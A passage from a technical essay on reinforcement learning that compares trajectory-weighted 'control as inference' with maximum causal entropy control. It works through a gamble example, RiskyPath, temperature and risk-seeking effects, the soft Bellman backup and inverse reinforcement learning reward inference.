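| Gamble and lose | 0.9 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.049 |

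The gamble's value is log(14.841 + 0.900) = 2.756, against 1 for the safe action, so the policy assigns the gamble probability 0.853. The tilted chance of winning a gamble is 14.841/15.741, or 94%, instead of 10%. At those odds, the average reward from a gamble would be 4.714. The KL divergence of the tilted odds from the true odds is 1.958, and subtracting this from the average reward again gives 2.756.

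The average reward under the weighted distribution is 0.147 × 1 + 0.804 × 5 = 4.17. No policy can achieve this, because the highest possible average reward in this problem is 1. When the agent follows the computed policy, it wins one gamble in ten and earns an average of 0.57. Choosing between the two actions by tossing a coin would earn an average of 0.75.

The result is worse if the modeller leaves out the transition probabilities altogether, which amounts to using the formula for deterministic dynamics in a problem that involves chance. The weights are then 2.718, 148.413 and 1, and the policy gambles with probability 0.982, because the weight of the winning trajectory is no longer multiplied by the chance of winning. This version also depends on how finely the modeller describes the states. An action that leads at random to one of ten rooms, each with reward 0, would get a value of log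 10 = 2.303, more than the safe payment of 1.

With the transition probabilities included, the method distorts losses as well as wins. If the gamble lost 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise paid nothing, its expected reward would be −0.5, but the log-mean-exp backup gives −0.105, as if the agent could avoid the loss for a small penalty.

The size of the prizes also matters. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) considers a choice between two actions that each pay either 1 or 0, with different probabilities. The method based on optimality variables exponentiates the reward before averaging, whereas entropy-regularised control averages first. If the probabilities of receiving 1 are 0.9 and 0.1, the two methods choose the better action with probability 0.685 and 0.690 respectively. The difference is small because a prize of 1 is modest at temperature 1. Both methods give the higher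 rank to the action that is more likely to pay, because the two actions offer the same prize. Trajectory weighting gets the ranking wrong only when the options differ in their possible payoffs as well as the probabilities of those payoffs, as in the gamble example.

### Lowering the temperature

Under causal entropy, lowering the temperature brings the policy closer to ordinary reward maximisation. One might expect the same here, with optimism fading along with the entropy bonus. Instead it gets worse:

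| Temperature | Value of the gamble | Probability of gambling | Tilted chance of winning | Promised reward | Earned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.491 | 0.155 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2.76 | 0.853 | 0.943 | 4.17 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 3.85 | 0.997 | 0.9996 | 4.98 | 0.50 |
| Towards 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.50 |

This happens because α multiplies the whole KL divergence, so it sets both the weight on random actions and the penalty for assuming lucky outcomes. Lowering α reduces that penalty. As α approaches zero, the agent takes whichever action has the best possible outcome, however unlikely. When α is very large, the gamble's value falls to its true expected reward of 0.5. The policy prefers the gamble whenever α is below about 3.31.

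Only the ratio of reward to temperature matters, so multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. With this method, scaling up the rewards makes the agent more optimistic as well as more decisive.

### Risk-seeking exponential utility

A short expansion shows what the backup adds to the expected reward. Let X be the random value that follows an action, with mean m and variance v. When α is large, the exponential of X/α is close to 1 + X/α + X²/(2α²). Taking the expectation and then the logarithm gives

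log E[exp(X/α)] ≈ m/α + (E[X²] − m²)/(2α²),

and multiplying by α gives

α log E[exp(X/α)] ≈ m + v/(2α).

The method adds a bonus for variance that is inversely proportional to the temperature. The gamble has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 2.25. At temperature 10 the approximation gives 0.61, close to the exact 0.63. At temperature 1 it gives 1.63 instead of 2.76, and at temperature 0.1 it gives 11.75, more than twice the prize. It can also get the sign wrong, as it does at temperature 1 for the gamble that can only lose, where it gives +0.63. The approximation explains the direction of the bias, but calculations should use the exact formula.

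The formula is exact when the reward is normally distributed. Noise affects the policy only if some options are noisier than others. *Not all uncertainty is alike* analyses a model in which the reward noise has the same variance in every state, so the noise adds the same bonus everywhere and cancels out of the inference.

Economists have a name for the exact expression. An agent with exponential utility ranks uncertain returns by the average of exp(βX), where β > 0 makes it risk-seeking. The certainty equivalent is the sure payment that the agent would value equally:

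(1/β) log E[exp(βX)].

With β = 1/α, this is the log-mean-exp. Maddison, Lawson and colleagues (2017), in *Particle Value Functions*, interpret it as the smallest sure return for which the agent would give up its chance to play. Here, the agent would refuse a sure return of 2.70 to keep a gamble that returns 0.50 on average. Sign conventions vary between papers. For example, *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) defines β with the opposite sign, so positive values mean risk aversion.

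Exponential utility is a consistent preference, even if one objects to its risk-seeking. Maddison and colleagues trace it to the assumption that adding a fixed amount to every return raises the certainty equivalent by the same amount. Decisions then do not depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, so the backward calculation needs only the current state. Someone who wants to seek risk, for example to find rare rewards during training, could choose this objective deliberately. The problem is adopting it by accident, through a formula meant to add randomness to the agent's choices.

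Trajectory weighting applies exponential utility to chance events and a softmax to actions. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues separate the two. In the gamble example, always gambling achieves the highest exponential utility of any policy, 2.756. Summing over all trajectories gives log 18.46 = 2.916, which is higher because it includes a bonus for giving both actions some probability.

In *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, Ito and Kashima (2024) investigate what the policy from the optimality variables optimises when the dynamics are stochastic, which they say nobody had established. They define a family of objectives with a risk parameter η, each of which includes the logarithm of the policy's probabilities. As η approaches 0, the objective becomes expected reward plus causal entropy. Positive values of η make the agent avoid risk, and negative values make it seek risk.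 As η falls towards −1, the optimal policy converges to the one from the optimality variables. In the gamble example at temperature 1, the probability of gambling is 0.378 at η = 0 and 0.623 at η = −0.5, and it approaches 0.853 as η falls towards −1. The result holds only as a limit because at η = −1 the policy cancels out of the objective, so every policy that gives all actions some probability scores the same.

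### RiskyPath

Gleave and Toyer illustrate the danger with a problem called RiskyPath, which they simplified from an example in Ziebart's thesis. The agent can take a two-step path that always reaches the goal, or try a one-step shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a disaster the other half. The reward is 1 for the goal and −100 for the disaster, so the shortcut has an expected reward of −49.5.

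Gleave and Toyer say that the trajectory-level model would favour the shortcut if the discount factor γ is small enough, even though the true expected return is always higher on the sure path. The numbers bear this out. Assume a temperature of 1, rewards that arrive on entering a state, and no discount on the first step. The sure path is worth γ, because its reward comes one step later. The shortcut is worth

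log(0.5 · e¹ + 0.5 · e⁻¹⁰⁰) = 1 − log 2 = 0.307.

The disaster contributes almost nothing to the sum, so the agent values the shortcut at about the good outcome's reward minus log 2. It prefers the shortcut whenever γ is below 0.307.

Few applications discount that steeply, but the problem also occurs without discounting, because a softmax policy can take an action often even when another action is more likely. With no discounting, the sure path has a weight of e and the shortcut has half that, so the agent takes the shortcut one time in three. The model predicts an average reward of almost exactly 1, but the policy earns −15.8 on average. Under causal entropy, the probability of taking the shortcut would be about 10⁻²².

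Lowering the temperature raises the threshold, consistent with the gamble example. At temperature 0.1, the penalty for the good outcome is only 0.069, so the agent prefers the shortcut for any γ below 0.931.

The threshold also depends on how the modeller discounts. Discounting is equivalent to ending the episode early at random when computing expected values, but not under trajectory weighting, which also reweights the probability of an early end. If the sure path's second step occurred with probability γ, the threshold at temperature 1 would be 0.209 instead of 0.307.

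Making the disaster worse has no visible effect on the policy. If its reward were −1,000,000 instead of −100, the agent would still take the shortcut one time in three without discounting, and its average return would fall to about −167,000.

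## Computing a policy with causal entropy

The trajectory-level agent takes the shortcut in RiskyPath because its model lets it pay for better odds. Maximum causal entropy removes that possibility. The agent chooses only its policy, and the true dynamics determine what happens next. The objective is

J(π) = E[ Σ r(s_t,a_t) + α H(π(·|s_t)) ],

where the sum runs over the steps of the episode and the expectation is over the trajectories that π produces under the true dynamics. On average, the entropy terms add up to the causal entropy H(A||S), so the objective is expected reward plus temperature times causal entropy. Entropy is the average of −log π, so one can also think of each action as earning r(s,a) − α log π(a|s), which gives the agent a larger bonus for actions it rarely takes.

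### Solving the problem backwards

At the last step there is no future to consider. In each state s, the agent picks action probabilities to maximise

Σ_a π(a|s) [r(s,a) − α log π(a|s)].

The answer is the softmax, but Levine derives it in a way that extends to earlier steps. Define V(s) = α log Σ_a exp(r(s,a)/α). The expression above then equals

V(s) − α KL(π(·|s) ‖ exp((r(s,·) − V(s))/α)).

The subtracted term reaches its minimum of zero when the policy matches the second distribution. The best policy at the last step is therefore exp((r(s,a) − V(s))/α), and the highest value the agent can achieve from state s is V(s).

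One step earlier, an action brings its own reward and then leads to a state s' that the agent does not choose. From there the agent can get V(s'), regardless of how it arrived, because the dynamics are Markov. The action is therefore worth

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')].

This is the soft Bellman backup. The agent now faces the same problem as at the last step, with Q in place of r, so the same rearrangement gives

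V(s) = α log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α).

At temperature 1, the policy is simply exp(Q − V). The argument repeats until it reaches the first step.

The rearrangement also gives exactly how much lower any other policy scores than the best one. In each state the agent visits, it loses α times the KL divergence of its action probabilities from the best policy's. In the gamble example, always taking the safe action scores 1 on the objective, while the best policy scores 1.474. The difference of 0.474 is the KL divergence in this case, −log 0.622, because the best policy takes the safe action with probability 0.622.

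### The algorithm

Ziebart and colleagues gave the procedure in 2010. With a temperature included, it runs as follows:

1. At the last step T, set Q_T(s,a) = r(s,a) for every state and action.
2. For each state, compute V_t(s) = α log Σ_a exp(Q_t(s,a)/α).
3. Set the policy for this step: π_t(a|s) = exp((Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s))/α).
4. Move back one step: Q_t−1(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V_t(s').
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the policy for the first step is complete.

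If the reward depends on the next state, as it does in the gamble example, one can average it over the next states before starting. The policy can differ between time steps, because an agent near the end of an episode has less future to plan for. In step 2, exponentiating a large Q divided by a small α can produce a number too large for a computer to store. Subtracting the largest Q in the state before exponentiating, and adding it back afterwards, avoids this without changing the result.

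Replacing the log-sum-exp in step 2 with an ordinary maximum gives value iteration, the standard algorithm for maximising expected return. The procedure therefore needs the same information about the environment as value iteration and takes about as much computation.

If a problem has no last step, one adds a discount factor γ below 1, so that Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')], and repeats the two backups from any starting guess until the values stop changing. Rawat notes that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, the same guarantee as for value iteration. With γ = 0.9, cutting the error to a hundredth of its initial size takes at most 44 passes. The limit is unique, and the resulting policy does not depend on the time step.

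### Where the average sits

Trajectory weighting uses the same formulas for V and π. Only the formula for Q differs:

| Method | Value of an action |
|---|---|
| Trajectory weighting | r(s,a) + α log E[exp(V(s')/α)] |
| Causal entropy | r(s,a) + E[V(s')] |

The second rule equals r(s,a) + α log exp(E[V(s')/α]), because the logarithm undoes the exponential. In this form, both rules average over next states, exponentiate and take a logarithm, but causal entropy averages before exponentiating and trajectory weighting averages afterwards.

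Jensen's inequality settles which is larger. The exponential function curves upwards, so the average of several exponentials is at least the exponential of the average:

E[exp(V(s')/α)] ≥ exp(E[V(s')/α]).

Taking logarithms preserves the order, so for the same next-state values, the trajectory-level backup is never below the causal one. Since the formula for V increases with every Q, the inequality also holds at every earlier step of the episode, and trajectory weighting assigns every state and action at least as high a value as causal entropy does. In the gamble example, the average of the exponentials is 15.74, with logarithm 2.756, and the exponential of the average is 1.65, with logarithm 0.5.

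The difference affects everyday control as well as lotteries. Suppose a vehicle at distance s from the centre of its lane makes a correction a, at a cost of a²/2, and then a gust of wind with mean zero and variance σ² pushes it sideways. The final cost is half the squared distance from the centre. At temperature 1, the causal policy corrects by s/2 on average, however strong the wind, because the gusts add the same expected cost whatever the vehicle does. Trajectory weighting corrects by s/(2 + σ²) on average, which is only a tenth of the distance when the variance is 8, as if the wind would blow the vehicle back into its lane. Ziebart and colleagues give an exact causal-entropy solution, in any number of dimensions, for problems like this one with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs.

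### Freezing the transition factors

Levine also derives the soft Bellman backup from the optimality variables, the imaginary signals of success that produced the optimistic backup. The derivation uses variational inference, which approximates a difficult distribution p with the closest member q of a simpler family. "Structured" variational inference keeps some of the dependence between variables, in this case the dependence of each next state on the current state and action.

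The distribution to approximate is the reward-weighted trajectory distribution. At temperature 1 it is

p(τ) = (1/Z) · p(s₀) · ∏ P(s'|s,a) · exp(total reward),

where Z is the sum of all the weights. The approximation has the form

q(τ) = p(s₀) · ∏ P(s'|s,a) · ∏ π(a|s).

Levine freezes the starting probabilities and transition factors of q at their true values, so only the policy can vary. In the ratio q/p, these factors cancel, which leaves

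KL(q‖p) = log Z − E_q[Σ r(s,a) − log π(a|s)].

The expectation is the causal-entropy objective, and log Z does not depend on the policy, so the closest q is the one that maximises expected reward plus causal entropy. In the gamble example, log Z is 2.916 and the best policy scores 1.474, which leaves a divergence of 1.44. No policy can remove this divergence, because the reward-weighted distribution makes wins far more likely than they are under the true odds.

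Unusually, the approximation works better here than the exact answer, because it can only use what the agent controls. Levine adds that the method can handle other restrictions, such as a policy that cannot observe the full state.

The direction of the divergence also matters, because minimising KL(p‖q) with the same frozen transitions would lead back to trajectory weighting. Up to a constant, that divergence is −E_p[Σ log π(a|s)]. The policy that minimises it matches the action frequencies in the reward-weighted distribution, so it gambles with probability 0.853. The same thing happens if an engineer simulates random behaviour, weights each trajectory by the exponential of its reward and fits a policy to the weighted actions. Lucky trajectories still dominate the fit, even though every simulated transition follows the true dynamics.

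### Agreement under deterministic dynamics

When each action has only one possible next state, the two methods give the same policy. The proof works backwards. Both methods set Q equal to the reward at the last step, so they agree there on Q, V and the policy. Suppose they agree on V at some later step. One step earlier, an action leads to a single state s' with certainty, so

α log E[exp(V(s')/α)] = V(s') = E[V(s')].

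The two backups give the same Q, and therefore the same V and policy. By induction they agree at every step.

They also assign the same probability to every trajectory. Under deterministic dynamics, a possible trajectory's probability is the product of its policy factors, exp((Q − V)/α). At every step but the last, Q is the reward plus the V of the next state, which cancels the −V in the next factor. At the end, only the rewards and the first V remain:

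p(τ) = exp((total reward − V(s₀))/α).

This is the reward-weighted distribution, with exp(V(s₀)/α) as its normalising constant. Gleave and Toyer prove the result this way for a fixed starting state.

Even here, discounting can make the soft Bellman backup and trajectory weighting give different policies. Suppose the agent has no choice at the first step and chooses between rewards of 1 and 0 at the second, with γ = 0.5 and temperature 1. The soft Bellman backup gives the better action a probability of 0.731, as it would without discounting. Weighting trajectories by their discounted return shrinks the difference between the rewards to 0.5 and gives 0.622. Gleave and Toyer's proof covers discounting by raising each action's probability to the power γ^t, so the products of these terms along trajectories are no longer true probabilities.

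When the dynamics are deterministic, an agent that wants the highest return can also choose its whole list of actions in advance. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues explain that under stochastic dynamics, methods that look for the best fixed list fall short because a list cannot respond to events. The causal recursion accounts for these events by computing action probabilities for every state the agent might reach.

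### The gamble under four objectives

In the gamble example, V is log(e¹ + e^0.5) = 1.474 at temperature 1, and the probability of taking the gamble is exp(Q − V) = exp(0.5 − 1.474) = 0.378, as before. The average reward is 0.81, both in the model and in reality.

The soft value of 1.474 consists of 0.811 of expected reward and 0.663 of entropy. It is higher than any reward the agent could earn on average because it includes the entropy, not because it overestimates the reward. Comparing a soft value with actual returns requires subtracting the entropy first.

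The example has now produced four different probabilities of gambling:

| What the method maximises | Transition probabilities | Probability of gambling | Promised reward | Earned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward plus causal entropy | Fixed at the true values | 0.378 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Expected reward plus joint entropy | Fixed at the true values | 0.456 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Expected reward minus KL divergence from random actions under the true dynamics | Free | 0.853 | 4.17 | 0.57 |
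| Expected reward plus joint entropy | Free | 0.982 | 4.90 | 0.51 |

The promised reward is the average reward under the method's own trajectory distribution. It equals the earned reward whenever that distribution uses the true transition probabilities.

The table contains only two distinct objectives. If the transitions are fixed, the KL divergence in the third row is a constant minus the causal entropy, so fixing them turns the third row into the first and lowers the probability from 0.853 to 0.378. The fourth row is the version of trajectory weighting that leaves out the transition probabilities. Fixing the transitions turns it into the second row, which removes the optimism but leaves the bonus for noisy outcomes.

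The causal policy depends only on the average value of what follows an action. If the gamble were a sure payment of 0.5, or an even bet between winning 100 and losing 99, the agent would take it just as often. The method is therefore risk-neutral. Someone who wants a cautious agent has to build caution into the rewards, for example by making a loss of 99 lower the reward by more than a gain of 99 raises it.

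### A preference for options

The soft Bellman backup also explains why the agent gambles more, with probability 0.531, when losing leads to a second choice between two buttons that give no reward. At temperature 1, this choice makes the losing state worth log 2 = 0.693 instead of 0, which raises the gamble's value to 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.693 = 1.124. The agent's average reward falls from 0.81 to 0.73, even though the buttons don't change the rewards available to it.

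At temperature 0.1, the second choice adds 0.062 to the gamble's value, and the agent gambles with probability 0.012, compared with 0.007 without the buttons. The buttons multiply the odds of gambling by 1.87 at both temperatures, because the softmax divides the bonus by the same α that scales it. Lowering the temperature makes the preference for the buttons unimportant when one action has a clearly higher expected reward, but cannot remove it when the actions are tied, just as it cannot remove the preference for noise under joint entropy.

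The chance to make the same choice again has value too. In an example from Tolpin, the agent can take a reward of 1 and stop, or wait and receive nothing. Waiting ends the episode half the time and otherwise returns the agent to the same choice. If waiting always ended the episode, the agent would take the reward with probability 0.73. Because it may get to choose again, the probability falls to 0.55. If waiting returned the agent to the choice nine times in ten, the probability would be about 0.22 on each visit.

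Economists have studied the same preference in their own models, which share the soft Bellman equation (*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, 2025). *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) shows that an agent of this kind always prefers a larger menu of options. In the economists' version, some unobserved influence may make an extra option appealing, and the agent can ignore the option if it doesn't.

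Fudenberg and Strzalecki, who use temperature 1, propose subtracting κ log n from the value of any future choice among n options, where κ measures an aversion to choice. With κ = 0, the model is the usual one. With κ = 1, the entropy bonus becomes minus the KL divergence from picking uniformly at random. Two equally good options are then worth no more than one, so the two worthless buttons have no effect and the probability of gambling returns to 0.378.

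The correction can undervalue a later choice. Suppose the second choice were between a button with reward 0 and one with reward −5. With κ = 1, that choice would have a value of −0.69, and the agent would gamble with probability 0.246, as if pressing the wrong button were a serious risk, even though it would press that button less than 1% of the time. The correction also doesn't help with duplicates in the current choice, such as two identical safe buttons, because subtracting a constant from the value of a whole menu does not affect the choice within it.

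Which κ best describes people is an empirical question. Fudenberg and Strzalecki point out that agents with κ = 0 like to make decisions early, whereas those with κ of 1 or more put them off. They argue that, to the extent that people postpone decisions, this favours a positive κ. We cannot distinguish between values of κ in problems with a single choice, because all these models reduce to the same softmax there.

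### What the entropy bonus can cost

At any positive temperature α, the causal policy generally has a lower expected return than the best possible policy. The causal policy maximizes expected return plus an entropy bonus, so its total is at least as high as that of the policy with the highest return, whose entropy bonus cannot be negative. The loss in return therefore cannot exceed the causal policy's own entropy bonus, which is at most αT log n for an episode of T steps with n actions at each step. In the original gamble example, the limit is 0.693 and the actual loss is 0.189.

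For ten steps with four actions, the loss is at most 13.9α, so a temperature of 0.007 guarantees a loss below 0.1. Trajectory weighting has no comparable guarantee, as RiskyPath showed.

The limit also shows how large the loss can get in a long episode. Suppose an agent can either collect a reward of 10 and stop, or wander for ten steps, choosing at each step among four actions that earn no reward. At temperature 1, the entropy from wandering is worth 13.9, so the agent wanders 98% of the time.

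With continuous actions, such as steering angles, the limit disappears. The entropy of a uniform choice from an interval of length ℓ is log ℓ, which is negative when ℓ is less than 1 and has no lower bound. The entropy term therefore penalizes states where the agent must act precisely. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) illustrates this with an agent whose actions are numbers between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, an action within 0.1 of zero gives a reward of 1, and any other action gives −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1.

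If we ignore the slight discount in the example, the good state is worth log 0.2 + 1 = −0.61 at temperature 1, and the bad state is worth log 2 − 1 = −0.31. The agent goes to the bad state 57.5% of the time and gets an average reward of −0.15, although it could get 1. It prefers the good state only at temperatures below 0.87. Only the agent's choices are random in this problem, so trajectory weighting would give the same policy.

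Zhang and colleagues prove that adding states to any problem with continuous actions can make the maximum-entropy policy in a chosen state follow any distribution, without changing the return-maximising policy. Doing this for every state can make the maximum-entropy policy as bad as the worst policy in the original problem. The theorem concerns problems built to mislead, so it does not establish how often this happens in practice.

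Their experiments compared soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that learns maximum-entropy policies from experience, with an algorithm that does not use the maximum-entropy objective. Soft actor-critic did worse at controlling a fast vehicle, a quadrotor and a four-legged robot, but better on three other tasks, where the extra randomness helped it escape poor solutions. Because the two algorithms also differ in other ways, a more direct test was to modify soft actor-critic to ignore future entropy wherever including it greatly changed the values of the actions. This corrected most of its mistakes with the vehicle and the quadrotor.

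Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, went further and removed future entropy from the values altogether, while still using entropy to keep the current choice random. In their large-scale tests, the simplified algorithm performed as well as the original or better. In the gamble with the two worthless buttons, this change would make the losing state worth 0 again and restore the probability of 0.378. In general, the resulting policy no longer maximises expected reward plus causal entropy, so it lacks the forecaster's worst-case guarantee. This matters mainly to someone who wants to predict another person's choices, rather than to an engineer who wants a high return.

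## Inferring rewards from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from records of behaviour, called demonstrations, and tests each candidate reward by predicting how someone with that reward would act. A modeller can therefore infer different preferences from the same demonstrations depending on whether they use trajectory weighting or causal entropy to make the predictions.

### Matching features

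The modeller first chooses features, measurable quantities the demonstrator might care about, such as minutes on the road, tolls paid or gambles won. The vector φ(s,a) lists the feature values produced by taking action a in state s, and F is the vector of their totals over an episode. The modeller usually assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), with unknown weights θ. The expected return is then θ·E[F].

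Abbeel and Ng pointed out in 2004 that any policy with the same expected features as the demonstrator earns the same expected return, whatever the reward weights are. If a driver averages 20 minutes and $2 in tolls per trip, a policy with the same averages is just as good by that driver's standards, even if nobody knows how the driver trades time against money.

Many policies can match the same features. If someone faces the same gamble twice and accepts it once on average, they might always accept the first and refuse the second, do the reverse, or toss a coin each time. Ziebart and colleagues add that usually none of the matching policies is optimal for any informative reward, because real demonstrators are inconsistent.

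Many rewards also explain the same policy. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Adding a bonus for entering a state and an equal penalty for leaving it doesn't change any choice, because the two cancel, provided the bonus is zero where episodes end. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, setting r(s,a) to log π(a|s), the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probability. For a person who gambles 37.75% of the time, this reward is −0.474 for the safe action and −0.974 for gambling, win or lose. It fits the behaviour perfectly but predicts no change if the chance of winning doubles, whereas someone who values the prize at 5 would then gamble half the time.

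The maximum-entropy principle selects one policy from all those that match. The two methods differ in which entropy they maximise to do this.

### The 2008 method

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues maximised the entropy of the distribution over whole trajectories, subject to matching the demonstrator's features. Under deterministic dynamics, this makes each possible trajectory's probability proportional to exp(θ·F). For stochastic dynamics, their paper multiplied in the transition probabilities:

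p(τ) = (1/Z(θ)) · p(s₀) · ∏ P(s'|s,a) · exp(θ·F(τ)).

This is the reward-weighted trajectory distribution with unknown weights. The method picks the θ that makes the demonstrated trajectories most likely.

The paper reached this formula through an approximation. If chance settled every outcome in advance, the agent would face a deterministic problem. The gamble example has two such problems, one in which the gamble would win, with probability 0.1, and one in which it would lose. The model applies the softmax to the trajectories in each problem and then averages over the problems. Each problem has its own normalising constant, which makes the average intractable when there are many problems. The paper therefore assumed that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and that the constant is the same in every problem.

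With a prize of 5, the constant is e + e⁵ ≈ 151 if the gamble would win and e + 1 ≈ 3.7 if it would lose, so the assumption is badly wrong. It is nearly right when the prize is close to zero, because luck then hardly matters. Even the exact average would be a strange model of a person, because it predicts that they would gamble 98% of the time when the gamble was going to win and 27% of the time when it was going to lose.

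The paper mainly applied its method to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Each turn on a road map leads to a known road, so the approximation was harmless. Rawat and Rust describe the study as an application of causal entropy, but this difference in description has no practical effect because the two methods agree on a deterministic map.

### The 2010 method

The causal method keeps the true dynamics and solves this problem:

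maximise H(A||S) over policies π, subject to E_π[F] = F̄,

where F̄ is the demonstrator's average feature totals. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to attach a price to each unit of mismatch. These prices are called Lagrange multipliers. If we write them as θ, the objective becomes

L(π,θ) = H(A||S) + θ·(E_π[F] − F̄).

For any fixed θ, the term θ·F̄ is constant. The remaining terms are the causal entropy and the expected total of θ·φ, and their sum is the objective of soft reinforcement learning with reward θ·φ at temperature 1. The multipliers are therefore the reward weights. This derives the reward from the matching constraint without assuming that the demonstrator was maximising anything.

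The soft Bellman backup gives the best policy for each θ. With a known starting state, its score is

g(θ) = V_θ(s₀) − θ·F̄,

and the correct weights are those that minimise g. The slope of g in each weight is the model's expected total for that feature minus the demonstrator's. The algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues follows:

1. Start with any weights θ.
2. Backward pass: run the soft Bellman backup with reward θ·φ, from the last step to the first, to get a policy.
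3. Forward pass: starting from the initial state, use the policy and the true dynamics to compute the probability of each state and action at each step. Multiply these probabilities by the features and add them up to get E_π[F].
4. Add a small multiple of F̄ − E_π[F] to θ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the features match.

Suppose the prize is the only unknown in the gamble example, and the feature is the number of wins. At a starting prize of 0, the model's probability of gambling is 26.9%, which gives 0.0269 expected wins per episode. The demonstrator averages 0.0378 wins, so the algorithm raises the prize.

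The weights are in units of temperature, because behaviour depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature. The algorithm has to visit every state twice per update, so large problems need methods based on samples.

### Maximum likelihood and small samples

The same weights also make the demonstrated actions most likely. At temperature 1, the logarithm of an action's probability is Q(s,a) − V(s), and Q(s,a) is the reward plus the average V of the next state. If that average always equalled the V of the state that came next, the V terms would cancel from one step to the next, leaving an average log-likelihood of

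θ·F̄ − V_θ(s₀) = −g(θ).

Minimising g would then be the same as maximising the likelihood. The full likelihood of a trajectory also includes its transition probabilities, but under the causal model these don't depend on θ.

Gleave and Toyer caution that the cancellation requires the demonstrations to follow the true dynamics exactly, which they may not do in a finite sample. The two methods' estimates can then differ greatly. In the earlier example, the person accepts the safe payment six times and gambles four times. Maximum likelihood uses only the actions, so it sets 0.1x − 1 equal to log(0.4/0.6), which gives a prize x of 5.95 however the gambles turned out. Suppose the model must match the observed wins instead. If one gamble won, the model can produce 0.1 wins per episode only by always gambling, so the estimated prize grows without limit. If none won, the estimate falls without limit.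 Matching the expected number of wins, 0.04 per episode, gives 5.95 again.

Sampling error is harder to remove with more features and longer episodes. Ziebart and colleagues note that penalising large weights can allow for it. The likelihood view also permits rewards that aren't weighted sums, such as the output of a neural network. Gleave and Toyer say that the feature-matching justification no longer holds for such rewards, but that the method still appears to work well in practice.

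### Convexity

Ziebart and colleagues treat the constrained problem as convex, which means it has no misleading local optima, while Gleave and Toyer describe it as "not convex in general". Both are right because they use different variables to describe the policy.

Suppose an agent makes two choices in a row. It goes right with probability p at the first and q at the second, and the only feature is whether it goes right both times. The expected feature is pq. If the demonstrator's average is 0.25, then p = 0.25 with q = 1 matches it, and so does p = 1 with q = 0.25. The point halfway between them, p = q = 0.625, has an expected feature of about 0.39, so it doesn't match. The matching policies therefore don't form a convex set when we describe them by their probabilities at each step.

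Ziebart and colleagues instead use the causally conditioned probabilities P(A||S), one for each complete sequence of states and actions. The halfway point between two policies then describes an agent that tosses a coin once, before the episode, and follows the chosen policy throughout. Both policies go right twice in a quarter of episodes, so the mixture does too. Averaging the probabilities at each step would be like tossing a new coin before every choice.

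The expected features are linear in these variables, and so is the requirement that later states have no influence on earlier actions. The causal entropy is concave because it is a sum of terms of the form −P log P, with fixed weights from the dynamics. A long episode has too many sequences to compute with these variables directly, but they are useful for proving that minimising g over a handful of weights solves the original problem.

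### Inferring the prize

Suppose the true prize is 5 and a person chooses according to the causal model, gambling 37.75% of the time and winning one gamble in ten. Three modellers with plenty of data want to infer the prize x. They all know the odds, the safe payment of 1 and the payoff of 0 for losing.

The causal modeller notes that the log-odds of gambling, log(0.3775/0.6225), are −0.5. In the model they equal 0.1x − 1, so x = 5.

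Another modeller fits the trajectory-level policy to the person's actions. Gambling has weight 0.1eˣ + 0.9, and the safe action has weight e. Matching the observed frequency requires a gambling weight of e^0.5 = 1.649, which gives x = 2.01.

The last modeller follows the 2008 method and fits the distribution to full trajectories, including their outcomes. The fit matches the frequency of wins, 0.0378 per episode. Solving

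0.1eˣ / (e + 0.9 + 0.1eˣ) = 0.0378

gives x = 0.35.

| Model | Fitted to | Inferred prize | Predicted chance of gambling | Predicted chance that a gamble wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal entropy | Actions or full trajectories | 5.00 | 0.378 | 0.100 |
| Trajectory weighting | Actions | 2.01 | 0.378 | 0.454 |
| Trajectory weighting | Full trajectories | 0.35 | 0.277 | 0.136 |

Trajectory weighting underestimates the prize because it is optimistic about the person's chances of winning. Someone who expected to win often would need only a modest prize to be tempted. With a prize of 5, trajectory weighting predicts that the person gambles 85% of the time. The person gambles much less than that, so fitting the model to their behavior lowers the estimated prize.

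Full trajectories make the error worse because they include the gambles' outcomes. Under trajectory weighting, a prize of 5 would mean that 94% of gambles win, but only 10% do in the data. The model can bring its winning rate close to 10% only by making winning worth hardly more than losing. If the safe payment were also unknown, the fit would set the prize to exactly 0 and the safe payment to 0.5. These values reproduce every frequency in the data but imply that the person doesn't care about winning.

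The inferred prizes would mislead anyone who used them to make decisions on the person's behalf. With the true prize, the gamble pays more on average than the safe payment once its chance of winning exceeds 20%. With a prize of 2.01, the threshold would be 50%, and with 0.35 the gamble would be a bad choice even if it always won. Using the same optimistic model to predict the person's choices doesn't cancel the error either. If the chance of winning rose to 40%, the person would gamble 73% of the time, but trajectory weighting with a prize of 2.01 predicts 57%.

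### Inferring costs

When the rare outcome is a loss, fitting the optimistic model to actions has the opposite effect. Suppose the gamble loses 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise pays nothing. The person would gamble 18% of the time. Under trajectory weighting, the probability of gambling never falls below 25%, because even an infinite loss removes only the losing trajectory, leaving nine-tenths of the gamble's weight. The estimated loss from the gamble therefore grows without limit.

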